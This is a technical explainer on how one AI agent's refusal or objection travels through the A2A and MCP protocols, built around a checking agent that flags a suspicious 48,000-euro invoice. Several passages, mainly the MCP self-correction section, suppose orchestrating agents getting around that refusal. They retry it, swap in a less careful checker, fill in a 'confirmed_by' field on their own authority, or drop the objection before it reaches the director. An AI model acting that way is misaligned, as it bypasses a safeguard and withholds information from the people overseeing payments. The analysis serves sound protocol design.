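# Refusals, Rejections and Warnings in Agent-to-Agent Protocols

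## How do AI agents hand work to one another, and what is an objection?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides, step by step, how to complete a task, though builders use the word loosely. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) pragmatically defines an agent as a component that uses a language model and can carry out tasks of several steps within a software system.

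Agents can hand work to one another. A company might run one agent that takes requests from staff and another that operates the bank accounts, and buy a third from a vendor to compare invoices with contracts. The principal is the person or organisation they all act for. The orchestrator takes the principal's request and divides the work. A subagent, at the end of the chain, does the delegated work. An intermediate agent may sit between them, receiving work from one agent and passing part of it to another.

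Sometimes a subagent finds a reason not to continue. An objection is a statement that the agents should not do a task, or should not do it in a particular way, with the reasons why.

### The 48,000-euro invoice

A finance director asks an orchestrator, A, to pay the month's invoices. A delegates the job to a payments agent, B. Before paying, B asks a checking agent, C, to compare each invoice with the supplier's contract and clear it for payment. On one invoice, for 48,000 euros, C finds that the bank details changed two days ago and do not match the contract. C concludes that the director should confirm the details by phone before anyone pays anything.

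C may be wrong, since suppliers do change banks. But a new account number on a large invoice is also a common sign of fraud, and a phone call is a small effort when 48,000 euros are at stake. C cannot contact the director, who could make that call. C replies to B, B replies to A, and only A talks to the director.

Working multi-agent code does not always return the reasons for a failure to the person who made the request. Predoaia and colleagues, at the University of York, built a system in which a coordinating agent asks a second agent to write a software model, then sends the draft to two supervising agents, one for syntax and one for meaning. If a supervisor finds a fault, the coordinating agent works the feedback into a new prompt and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. Their pseudocode ends with either a validated model or "failure". The agent that writes the next draft receives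 the supervisors' reasons, but the pseudocode has no step that passes them to the person who asked for the model. This design is sensible for software models, but if it were used for payments, the director would learn that something went wrong with an invoice and nothing about the bank account.

### What a protocol fixes and what it leaves open

A developer can have its own agents exchange messages in any form it likes, but agents from different companies need a convention. Without one, engineers in supply chains and financial services had to write custom code for each pairing of agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

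A communication protocol defines which fields a message can have, what type of value each field holds, and which fields the sender has to fill in. It may also list the states that a piece of work can be in. It sets out the duties of both sides using capitalized keywords such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2026) uses these keywords as defined in RFC 2119, an internet standards document from 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

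If a protocol has a field for reasons that a sender MAY fill in, a sender that leaves it empty breaks no rule. Under A2A's rules on errors, servers MUST return appropriate errors and SHOULD provide information that helps the client resolve the problem, so only the error itself is compulsory.

The protocol does not cover what happens inside an agent. A2A makes this a principle called "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, their plans or the workings of their tools. There are good commercial and security reasons for it, but in the invoice case it means B cannot look inside C to find out why C balked. B has only what C put into its message, and A has only what B put into the next one.

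Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that A2A also has no standard registry of agents and no fixed meaning for the skills an agent advertises, so matching a task to an agent takes either another model call or a custom routing table. B may therefore have picked C based on a short description, and may know little about how seriously to take C's doubts.

### A2A and MCP

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the founding organisations. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. The current version, 1.0, was the first stable one and was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare. The Linux Foundation's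 *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. An agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A client sends the agent a message, and the agent, acting as the server, either replies immediately with a message or opens a task. Each task has an identifier, a state from a fixed list that includes completed, failed and rejected, and, if it succeeds, an output called an artifact.

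The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, began as a way to connect a model to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced it on 25 November 2024. On 9 December 2025, Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* announced that Anthropic had handed it to the same Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the foundation, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol project's versioning page. The maintainers have moved their target for publishing the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. An MCP server offers data, prompt templates and tools, which are functions that a model can call. The client calls a tool by name and the server returns the result.

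The July release made MCP stateless, which the release announcement calls its highlight (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection. If C answers a call from B with an objection and B calls again, nothing in the protocol links the two calls unless B sends an identifier that does so.

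An appendix to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an agent that accepts a complex task over A2A and then uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach the tools it needs. But a "tool" is anything that answers a call, so it can be another agent. Predoaia and colleagues report a growing tendency among practitioners to use MCP in this way, and they built their own system twice, once on each protocol. The MCP version was lighter, but the developers had to write the handling of conversations and task states themselves. A2A supplied both but added considerable complexity. These findings come from a single scenario, and Predoaia and colleagues present them only as design observations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team, which maintains MCP, also write in their November 2026 roadmap that the caller is increasingly an agent, which may be acting for an absent user or starting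 sub-agents of its own.

So C's objection might have to travel over A2A, MCP, or one and then the other. In both protocols, the client sends a request and the server answers it, so B is a server to A and a client to C.

### Requests, results and errors

Underneath, both protocols can use JSON-RPC 2.0, a small convention for asking another program to run a procedure. (MCP uses it for everything. A2A offers it as one of three equivalent options.) A request contains an identifier, the name of a method and its parameters. The reply repeats the identifier and contains either a `result` or an `error`. Here is a simplified MCP request from B to C, followed by two possible replies, of which C would send one:

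```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "clear_invoice",
            "arguments": {"invoice": "0412", "amount_eur": 48000}}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Cleared for payment."}]}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Missing protocol version"}}
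```

Strictly speaking, the request sketched above should get the error, because it leaves out the `_meta` field. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to state the protocol version and the client's capabilities in that field, and a server MUST reject a request without them.

An error has an integer code, a short message and an optional `data` member that can hold any value. JSON-RPC defines five standard codes, for unreadable JSON (-32700), an invalid request (-32600), an unknown method (-32601), invalid parameters (-32602) and an internal error (-32603). All five concern the message or the software handling it, and none means that the server understood the request and declines it. C could put a page of reasons into `data`, but JSON-RPC doesn't define what they mean, and B's software would have no particular reason to look there. A third kind of message, the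 notification, has no identifier and gets no reply.

A `result` means that the server handled the request, even if the task failed or was refused. A rejected A2A task comes back inside a `result`, and so does a report that an MCP tool failed. Anyone looking for a refusal has to check both whether the response is a `result` or an `error` and what it contains.

### Five things C might mean

C's answer to B about the 48,000-euro invoice is something other than a plain "cleared". It could mean any of five things, and each calls for a different next step.

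| What C means | In the invoice case | What B should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived properly | B's message lacks the invoice number | Correct the message and send it again |
| I cannot | C has no access to the supplier's contract | Give C access, or find another checker |
| I tried and failed | The connection to the contract archive broke halfway through | Try again later |
| I will not | C could clear the invoice but declines, because the account does not match the contract | Stop, and take the reasons to someone with authority |
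| I will, but I am worried | C clears the invoice and reports the changed account | Decide whether to hold the payment, and tell the director |

Words such as "will not" and "worried" describe what C's message conveys to B. They imply nothing about what goes on inside the model.

Confusing these meanings does damage because an agent should retry after a broken connection but not after a refusal. B might treat C's refusal as a routine fault to recover from, so it asks C four more times, or goes to a cheaper checker that never opens the contract, and gets the invoice cleared.

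"I cannot" and "I will not" are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The practical test is whether a more capable agent, or one with more access, could properly do the job instead. Suppose C's operator has forbidden it to clear any invoice whose account differs from the contract. If C merely lacks the contract, an agent with access to it could do the job, so C is unable. If the account is wrong, every honest checker would face the same problem, so C is refusing even if it says it cannot clear the invoice.

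In the example, C refuses to clear the invoice unless the director confirms the details. This is harder to express than an unconditional refusal, because B has to stop and a particular human has to act.

### Five tests

Whether a protocol can carry such an objection depends partly on C's reply to B and partly on what happens further up the chain. The same five questions apply to every mechanism in A2A and MCP that might carry one.

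1. **Is a refusal distinguishable from a failure?** B is software, and software often acts on a code or a state label before any model reads the accompanying text. The difference has to be there in a form that a program can check.

2. **Is there room for the reasons?** "Declined" will not persuade a busy director to phone a supplier. C's grounds are the date of the change, the two account numbers and the contract, and the message needs somewhere to put them. It also matters whether C has to fill that place or merely may.

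3. **Can C address the objection to a person above?** The word "user" is a trap here. The A2A Project's *Key concepts* counts an automated service as a user just as much as a human being. In A2A messages the role "user" marks anything that a client sends to a server, so B's instructions to C carry that role although no person wrote them. A request for "user input" from C is in the first place a request to B.

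4. **Must an intermediate agent pass it on?** This is MUST in the RFC 2119 sense. If the specification has only MAY, or is silent, then B can drop the objection, A can pay the invoice, and both of them conform.

5. **Would a change or an omission show?** B might boil C's finding down to "one invoice has a data issue". It need not intend to mislead anyone, as language models condense the material they receive all the time. The director could catch the change if C's original wording came along with the summary, or if C had signed it. An omission is worse, because a missing message leaves nothing to inspect. To notice it, the director would need some independent reason to expect word from C, such as a record showing that C had checked the invoice at all.

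## What does an A2A agent send when it rejects, fails or pauses a task?

B has sent invoice 0412 to C over A2A and is waiting for the answer. By default, C's server holds its reply until the task has ended or C needs something from B, so a rejection comes back as the direct answer to B's request. (If B sets `returnImmediately` to true, it gets the task back at once and has to poll for changes or follow a stream of updates.) Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a rejection could look like this:

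```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"task": {
   "id": "task-88",
   "contextId": "ctx-12",
   "status": {
     "state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
     "timestamp": "2026-12-03T09:14:00.000Z",
     "message": {
       "messageId": "msg-c-1", "taskId": "task-88", "contextId": "ctx-12",
       "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
       "parts": [
         {"text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account on it changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. The finance director should confirm the new account by phone before anyone pays."},
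         {"data": {"invoice": "0412", "amountEur": 48000,
                   "accountChangedOn": "2026-12-01",
                   "accountOnInvoice": "ending 4471",
                   "accountInContract": "ending 9020"}}
       ]}}}}}
```

C's server generates the task's `id`. The `contextId` groups the tasks and messages of one conversation, so B's questions about this month's invoices can all share one. A task has three more fields, which C left out here: `artifacts` for the work's outputs, `history` for messages the two sides exchanged, and `metadata` for any key-value pairs C's developer wants to add.

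A task must have only an `id` and a `status`, and the status must have only a `state`. The status can also include a timestamp and a message. If C writes a message, the message must have an identifier, a role and at least one part. Each part holds text, the bytes of a file, a link or structured JSON data. C used a text part for whoever reads the message and a data part for software. C's developer had to make up names such as `accountInContract` because A2A has no vocabulary for rejection reasons.

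### Eight states and a placeholder

Version 1.0 has nine possible values for `state`, each with the prefix `TASK_STATE_`.

| Kind | State | Definition in version 1.0, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Active | working | The agent is processing the task |
| Interrupted | input-required | The agent needs more user input to proceed |
| Interrupted | auth-required | The agent needs authentication to proceed |
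| Terminal | completed | The task finished successfully |
| Terminal | failed | The task finished with an error |
| Terminal | canceled | Cancellation ended the task before completion |
| Terminal | rejected | The agent decided not to perform the task |
| None | unspecified | The state is unknown or indeterminate |

An agent has no reason to choose "unspecified". Ghumare explains that it exists because A2A's data format needs a value for zero. Google Cloud's reference for these objects, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, has the same nine definitions word for word.

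The definitions are brief. A fault in C's software, a broken connection to the contract archive and an unreadable invoice are all errors, so B can't tell from the "failed" state whether another attempt could succeed. For protocol errors, A2A servers SHOULD use different codes for temporary and permanent faults and MAY add advice on when to retry, but a failed task has no field for such a code or advice.

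The two interrupted states, input-required and auth-required, keep the task open. In the specification's example of input-required, a client asks an agent to book a flight, the agent asks where it should leave from and go to, and the client answers in a new message with the same task identifier. Auth-required covers both an agent that needs an access token to call another service and one that needs a human's approval before a destructive action. C could plausibly use auth-required for the invoice, treating the director's phone call as the missing approval.

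### "Can't or won't"

Under the full definition of "rejected", an agent may reject a task while creating it or "later once an agent has determined it can't or won't proceed".

The rejected state covers both inability and refusal. C rejects the task if it can't proceed because it has no access to the contract, and also if it has the contract but won't proceed because it sees the wrong account. These cases call for different next steps, but a program that reads only `state` can't tell them apart, and no reason code accompanies the state.

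An agent that can't do a task can also report it as failed. C might try to open the contract, get an "access denied" from the archive, and report that the task finished with an error. A different developer might have C check its access first and reject the task. Both conform to A2A, because the definitions of the states contain no MUST or SHOULD about which one to use.

The task's final state also doesn't show when C decided to reject it. C might reject every invoice above 40,000 euros as soon as the request arrives, without examining it. Or C might set the task to "working" and compare the invoice with the contract before rejecting it. The second rejection deserves more attention because it rests on evidence about that invoice, but both end in the same state. B can tell them apart only if it saw the task in the "working" state or if C recorded what it did.

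The state applies to the whole task. Suppose B had put thirty invoices into one task, and one of them had a bad account. C would have to either reject all thirty or complete the task and mention the problem somewhere in the output. One task per invoice is the better design for handling objections, though A2A has no rule about it.

There are decent reasons for a broad definition. Inability and refusal overlap, for instance when C's operator has forbidden it to clear certain invoices. An agent may also have good cause to withhold its reasons, since a fraud checker that explains each rejection in detail shows fraudsters how to pass next time. A2A already limits what errors reveal in a similar way, in that servers SHOULD NOT let a client learn whether a task doesn't exist or is one the client can't access. But this only supports letting C withhold its reason. A short list of codes that included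 "not disclosed" would also allow that, and would still let C mark a plain refusal.

How much the merger matters depends on how B's developer wrote B. If B passes C's text to a language model, the model can easily tell "I have no access to the contract" from "the account is wrong". B may confuse the two if ordinary code acts on the label before the model reads the text, or if C sent no text.

Developers can at least handle rejection separately from failure. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, raises one exception when a remote task fails and a different one when it is rejected. Each exception carries the final task with its status and history, so B's developer can retry after a failure and read C's message after a rejection. But the two exceptions share a parent class, so a developer can also catch that class and handle both the same way.

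### A rejected task stays rejected

Suppose the director phones the supplier that afternoon and the new account turns out to be genuine. B cannot report this on the rejected task. A terminal task accepts no further messages, and C's server answers any attempt with an `UnsupportedOperationError`. *Life of a Task*, a guide in the A2A documentation, calls this task immutability: a task that has reached a terminal state cannot restart, and any follow-up has to be a new task in the same context. B would send something like this:

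```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-b-2", "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "contextId": "ctx-12", "referenceTaskIds": ["task-88"],
   "parts": [{"text": "The finance director confirmed the new account by phone today. Please clear invoice 0412."}]}}}
```

The guide's main reasons for the rule are that each request becomes a separate unit of work, clients can rely on the record of a finished task, and agent developers never have to decide whether to reopen an old task or start another.

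For an objection the rule is mostly good news. However long B argues, the first task cannot turn from rejected into completed, so C's original decision stays on record for as long as C's server keeps the task. (Servers may delete old tasks, after which a request for one returns "task not found".)

The weak point is that B has to link the two tasks. Clients SHOULD list related tasks in `referenceTaskIds`, and agents SHOULD use them to understand a follow-up request, but neither is a MUST, and agents may let a context expire. If B leaves out both the context and the reference, C receives what looks like a new invoice. Unless C keeps its own records, it cannot tell that it rejected the same invoice an hour earlier. C also cannot check B's claim that the director phoned.

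### Errors are about the request

C's server can also reply with a protocol error in place of a result. A2A adds nine errors of its own to the standard ones of JSON-RPC. These five are the likeliest to come up between B and C:

| Error | JSON-RPC code | HTTP status | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TaskNotFoundError` | -32001 | 404 | B asks about a task that C's server has deleted |
| `TaskNotCancelableError` | -32002 | 400 | B tries to cancel the task after C rejected it |
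| `UnsupportedOperationError` | -32004 | 400 | B sends a message to the rejected task |
| `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` | -32005 | 400 | B sends the invoice in a file format that C cannot read |
| `ExtensionSupportRequiredError` | -32008 | 400 | C requires an optional addition to A2A that B has not declared |

All five concern the request or the state of the software, and none records a decision about the invoice. The unreadable file is a borderline case because it is a kind of "I cannot". B can therefore receive an "I cannot" as a protocol error or under either of two task states.

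Servers also turn requests away because of who sent them. The error list of A2A's Go library, on pkg.go.dev, includes one error for a caller without valid credentials and another for a caller without permission. These are refusals of a sort, but they depend on B's credentials or permissions, so a client with the right ones could send the same invoice and have it checked.

A rejected task, by contrast, is an ordinary result, and in the specification's examples results have HTTP status 200 OK. An operations team that monitors its agents by counting HTTP errors would therefore miss C's refusal to clear 48,000 euros.

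Protocol errors also come with better explanations than rejections do. Every A2A error MUST have a code and a human-readable message. Over plain HTTP and gRPC, the two alternatives to JSON-RPC, A2A's own errors MUST also contain a standard machine-readable `reason`, such as `TASK_NOT_FOUND`. So if B mistypes a task identifier, its code receives an error that identifies the exact problem, but if C rejects the invoice, B's code receives only the task's state and whatever C chose to add.

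### A refusal without a task

C does not have to create a task at all. It could send its refusal as a plain message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-c-1", "contextId": "ctx-12", "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
   "parts": [{"text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account does not match the contract."}]}}}
```

The protocol allows this. According to *Life of a Task*, agents can use messages to negotiate whether and on what terms they will accept a task before they commit to it. Some simple agents never create tasks and answer everything with messages.

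But a message has no `state` field. "I will not clear invoice 0412" and "Invoice 0412 is cleared" arrive in the same form, so a client has to read the text to tell them apart. Ghumare warns developers that client code has to accept a message without a task as a complete answer. Code that does only this will record C's refusal as the result of the check.

The refusal is also harder to find later because, without a task, it has no task identifier. If B and C then create a task, its history may not include their earlier messages.

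C can refuse with a message only before it creates a task. After that, it has to answer with task objects, and the Python library for version 1.0 raises an error if an agent sends a message after a task. If C accepts the invoice, reads the contract and then refuses, it has to report the refusal as a task state.

### How rejected and auth-required entered A2A

Version 0.2.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which was online by the end of May 2025, already has both states, although the comparison table in Ghumare's guide lists them among the changes of version 1.0. In an earlier copy of the documentation on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, agents that need extra credentials are supposed to return input-required, so auth-required seems to have been added within about two months of the protocol's launch.

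The wording changed more than the list did. Version 0.2.1 defines a rejected task as one that ended "due to rejection by remote agent", which is circular and does not mention inability. The phrase "can't or won't" came later, so a developer who read just the old text could reasonably have used "rejected" only for refusals. The old text also gave "server-side policy" as a possible cause of cancellation. If its operator's policy forbids clearing the invoice, C might therefore have reported the task as canceled, a third label for the same event. Version 1.0 dropped that example without saying who may cancel a task or why.

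The rules on task immutability also became stricter. According to a comment in version 0.2.1, a client's message could "create, continue or restart a task", but version 1.0 no longer allows restarting.

### Only authorization has a rule for the chain

The largest change is to the auth-required state. In version 0.2.1, an agent that lacked credentials SHOULD move the task to that state and describe what it needed, and the client would then fetch the credentials and send them. The text did not cover a client that was itself working for someone else.

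Under version 1.0 of A2A, if agent C is working on a task for agent B and needs B to obtain an authorization, C MUST set the task's state to auth-required. It MUST also explain in the status message what it needs, unless the two agents have arranged the details some other way. B can then negotiate, refuse the request, obtain the authorization itself or contact a person or another agent who can give it. If B is itself working on a task for agent A, it can also pass the request to A by setting that task to auth-required, and A can do the same if it has a client of its own. Ghumare writes that authorization requests "chain the same way delegation does".

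B doesn't have to pass the request on, because the sentence that allows it to do so uses a lower-case "may" rather than MUST or SHOULD. If B does pass it on, it SHOULD follow the same rules as C, including the one about giving an explanation, but B writes its own explanation and doesn't have to copy C's. Ghumare notes that an agent must not treat the auth-required state as permission to act, or assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

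A2A's rules on tasks, errors and authorization contain nothing similar for rejection. When C rejects the invoice, B conforms to A2A whether it rejects its own task, reports it as failed, finds another checker or completes the task without the clearance.

Some of this difference makes sense. An authorization request names a specific thing that someone further up may be able to provide, while many rejections are trivial. A finance director doesn't need to know that an agent rejected a task because it doesn't handle Portuguese invoices, and directors who received every rejection would soon start ignoring them. But the rejected state has no field that distinguishes a rejection like this from one prompted by a suspicious bank account, so A2A would need to add one before it could require that only serious rejections be sent to the top.

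### The same finding under three labels

C's finding does not determine which state C reports. With the identifiers left out and the text shortened, here is the finding once as a failure and once as a request for input:

```json
{"state": "TASK_STATE_FAILED",
 "message": {"role": "ROLE_AGENT",
   "parts": [{"text": "Could not clear invoice 0412. The bank account does not match the contract."}]}}

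{"state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
 "message": {"role": "ROLE_AGENT",
   "parts": [{"text": "The bank account on invoice 0412 does not match the contract. Has the finance director confirmed the new account by phone?"}]}}
```

| State | What B's software can conclude | What it cannot conclude | Can B answer on the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | C decided not to do the task | Whether C was unable or unwilling | No |
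| failed | The task ended with an error | Whether C decided anything, or whether a retry would help | No |
| input-required | C has paused and is waiting for something | Whether C objects to the payment | Yes |

"Failed" is the worst choice for C because it can lead to retries, and a less careful checker could then clear the invoice. C's text is accurate, but B's code may never read it.

"Rejected" matches C's decision most closely, and it stops the check. But it better fits an unconditional refusal, and C would clear the invoice if the director confirmed the account. If C rejects the task, B has to open another one to get the invoice cleared.

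"Input-required" handles the condition well. The task stays open, B sends the confirmation, and C finishes the check. But a serious objection produces the same state as a question about a missing invoice number, so software can't tell them apart by state. B might answer the question itself, and the question might never reach the director. If B cancels the task instead of answering, the final state is "canceled", and C's question remains only in the task history, if C's server stored it there.

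A2A partly passes the test of distinguishability. Refusals and failures have different labels that a program can check, which is more than the standard JSON-RPC errors offer. But a refusal has the same label as an inability to do the task, no rule requires C to use the right label, and a refusal sent as a plain message has no label.

On room for reasons A2A does very well, up to the point where C has to use the room. A status message can hold any number of parts, so C could attach the contract, the invoice and a page of argument. It can also send this and nothing else:

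```json
{"id": "task-88", "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED"}}
```

That is a valid rejection. An agent doesn't have to explain why it refuses a payment, although it must normally explain a request for authorization.

Even a full explanation may be lost, because it is sent in a message. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information", since a client that loses its connection may miss some of them and the server decides which ones to keep. The risk is smaller for the message attached to a final state, which B can fetch along with the task, than for anything C mentions while still working. If C reports the changed account in a progress update and later rejects the task without repeating it, the reason for the rejection may no longer be available to anyone who looks for it.

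C can protect itself by also writing its finding into an artifact, which is where results should go in A2A. The task object doesn't restrict artifacts to completed tasks. But B's developer would have to expect an artifact on a task that wasn't completed, and a client that lists its tasks receives artifacts only if it asks for them.

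## What does an MCP server send when it cannot or will not do what was asked?

Suppose C offers its check as an MCP tool. B calls `clear_invoice` for invoice 0412, and C again finds that the bank account does not match the contract. MCP has no counterpart to A2A's rejected state. C can send its refusal as one of two kinds of error or in the content of an ordinary result.

### Two routes for errors

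The 2026-07-28 rules for tool calls are in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools*. A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request or the server: the tool does not exist, the message lacks the required form, or the server has broken down. If B asks for a tool that C does not have, C's server replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9,
 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: approve_invoice"}}
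```

A tool execution error is a result with the flag `isError` set to true. It covers failures of outside services, invalid inputs and "business logic errors", a term that the specification leaves undefined. C's refusal probably counts as a business logic error, since C is applying a rule about which invoices a company may pay:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 10,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
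   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account on it changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. The finance director should confirm the new account by phone before anyone pays."}],
   "isError": true}}
```

B's language model chooses which tools to call, and its client, which is ordinary software, sends the calls and receives the replies. Clients SHOULD show tool execution errors to the model, but they only MAY show it protocol errors, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, in the documentation of the official TypeScript library, describes a protocol error as one that "the model never sees". C therefore has a good reason to use `isError`, because the model will probably see its explanation.

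The Model Context Protocol uses the five standard JSON-RPC error codes. It also leaves -32000 to -32019 to codes that older implementations already use and reserves -32020 to -32099 for the specification. The reserved range has three codes so far, for mismatched headers, a missing client capability and an unsupported protocol version.

The three new codes do not cover a refusal either. C's developer may invent a code for it, such as 4001, and SHOULD pick a number outside JSON-RPC's reserved range. But a client can interpret 4001 only if its developer has heard of the code, and the message that comes with it may never reach the client's model.

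The refusal above also has one field that indicates success and another that indicates an error. Since July 2026, every result must include a `resultType`, and "complete" means that the request completed successfully and the result holds the final content. The only other value in the core protocol, "input_required", is for requesting more information from the client, so C's refusal is marked "complete". Both fields are accurate in a way, because C's server handled the call without trouble but C did not clear the invoice.

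### Why invalid inputs changed route

Until recently, the Model Context Protocol specification listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, and developers had to guess the difference. SEP-1303, an accepted proposal to change the protocol, classified all failures to validate a tool's arguments as tool execution errors.

The proposal's example is a tool for booking flights. The tool's schema can specify the format of a departure date but not that the date must be in the future, so a model might send a well-formed date that has already passed. If the server answered with a protocol error, the client intercepted it, and the model received no information about what was wrong. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when the user had given only a day and a month, and then repeated the same call three times.

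The model can correct the date if it sees the reason. The proposal supports this with the Cursor anecdote rather than measured success rates, but the mechanism is plausible. The change also helps C because it confirmed that explanations meant for a model belong in a tool execution error.

The goal of the change fits C less well. SEP-1303 was meant to let models correct themselves and finish tasks "without human intervention", but C asks for human intervention when it objects to a payment of 48,000 euros.

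### A refusal in a channel for corrections

Under the current specification, tool execution errors contain feedback that models can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". The TypeScript documentation recommends them for failures that the model can recover from, "with a message that names the fix". In its example, a model asks for a note called "drafts", which does not exist. The error lists the only existing note, "welcome", and the model retries with that name.

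A model that learns to expect this may treat a refusal as another obstacle to get past. If `clear_invoice` has an optional argument for the contract number, B's model could try the supplier's other contracts until it finds one with a matching account. Or if the tool has a `confirmed_by` argument, B's model might fill in "finance director", because C's message mentions the finance director, and call again. By naming the fix, as the documentation advises, C also described a call that would succeed.

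This is an inference from the wording of the specification and the library documentation, not an experimental finding, and it may be wrong. The sentence about retrying is addressed to developers and may never reach B's model. A capable model that reads "the finance director should confirm the new account by phone" could well stop, in which case the specification's framing does little harm.

The risk seems larger in the software around the model. A developer who has read that these errors are for self-correction may write a loop that returns every result marked `isError` to the model with an instruction to fix the arguments and try again. That loop would treat C's refusal the same way as a mistyped invoice number. A fairly simple experiment could test the model's part in this by giving a model the same refusal with the flag on and off, and counting how often it retries, looks for another checker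 or reports the problem.

Because MCP is stateless, C may not recognize the retries as retries. The specification suggests that tools that need to keep state between calls return an identifier, called a handle, for the caller to send back. C could label its refusal `check_88` and look it up on later calls. But the protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string, and B's model has to include it in each later call. If the model leaves it out, C checks the request as if it were new.

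A fresh check matters more for an agent than for a calculator, which returns the same sum every time. A language model can answer the same question differently on the fourth attempt, so B might obtain a clearance just by asking again, with no new evidence about the account. Servers MUST limit the rate of tool calls, which restricts the number of attempts in a given time but does not make an earlier refusal count against a later attempt.

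### Four meanings, one flag

The earlier table listed five things that C might mean. If C's developer follows the current guidance, four of them produce the same flag in MCP:

| What C means | Likely form in A2A | Form in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived properly (no invoice number) | input-required or a protocol error | `isError: true` |
| I cannot (no access to the contract) | rejected or failed | `isError: true` |
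| I tried and failed (the archive connection broke) | failed | `isError: true` |
| I will not (the account does not match) | rejected | `isError: true` |
| I will, but I am worried | completed | an ordinary result |

The missing invoice number is in this group because SEP-1303 treats a faulty argument as a tool execution error. A request whose MCP structure is malformed would still get a protocol error.

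The official TypeScript library makes the overlap hard to avoid. When the code behind a tool throws an exception, the library catches it and turns it into a result with `isError: true` and the exception's message as text. If the connection to the contract archive breaks and C's code does nothing about it, B receives this:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Connection to contract archive lost"}],
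 "isError": true}
```

It has the same fields as the refusal and differs only in its text. The library converts even protocol errors that the developer threw on purpose, except for an error that asks the user to open a web page. So a developer cannot send refusals as protocol errors with code 4001 from an ordinary tool in this library.

MCP's standard fields distinguish between kinds of failure less well than A2A's, which at least include a label for "can't or won't". A program that reads only MCP's standard fields cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost connection, so it has no sound basis for deciding whether to retry.

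### A tool can publish its own answers

C's developer can fix this for C alone. An MCP tool may have an output schema, which describes the fields of its results and which clients receive along with the list of tools. C's could look like this:

```json
{"name": "clear_invoice",
 "description": "Compare an invoice with its contract and clear it for payment",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"invoice": {"type": "string"},
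                  "amount_eur": {"type": "number"}},
   "required": ["invoice", "amount_eur"]},
 "outputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cleared", "refused", "unable"]},
     "reason": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["decision", "reason"]}}
```

Servers MUST return structured results that conform to a tool's output schema, and clients SHOULD check the results against it. With this schema, a refusal has its own value, "refused", and C has to send a reason with it. The reason could still be an empty string unless the schema sets a minimum length. B's developer can read the schema before the first call and write code that stops on "refused".

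Like A2A, MCP has no shared vocabulary for reasons. A strength of MCP is that each tool can publish its own vocabulary in a standard place, and the server must follow it.

There is a catch for refusals. The TypeScript library does not check results marked `isError` against the output schema. C can still put `decision` and `reason` in such a result, but if its code leaves them out, the library will not complain. To have the fields checked, C should send the refusal as an ordinary result without the error flag:

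```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"decision\": \"refused\", \"reason\": \"The bank account does not match the contract.\"}"}],
 "structuredContent": {
   "decision": "refused",
   "reason": "The bank account does not match the contract."}}
```

This is arguably the most accurate form, because C was asked to check the invoice and did, and the answer is no. But a client that wasn't written for C's schema will treat the call as successful. The approach works when B's developer has written code specifically for C. It is weakest when B picks an unfamiliar checker from a list at run time, because another vendor's checker may call the field `verdict` and the value "blocked".

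MCP also does not guarantee that C's reasons reach A. Clients SHOULD show errors to a model, but here that recommendation covers only B's client and B's model. When B then answers A, B is the server, and it writes a new result. Servers SHOULD name themselves in the metadata of each result, so the result that reaches A will normally name B. The protocol does not verify these names, and MCP's rules for tool results do not require B to include C's text or name.

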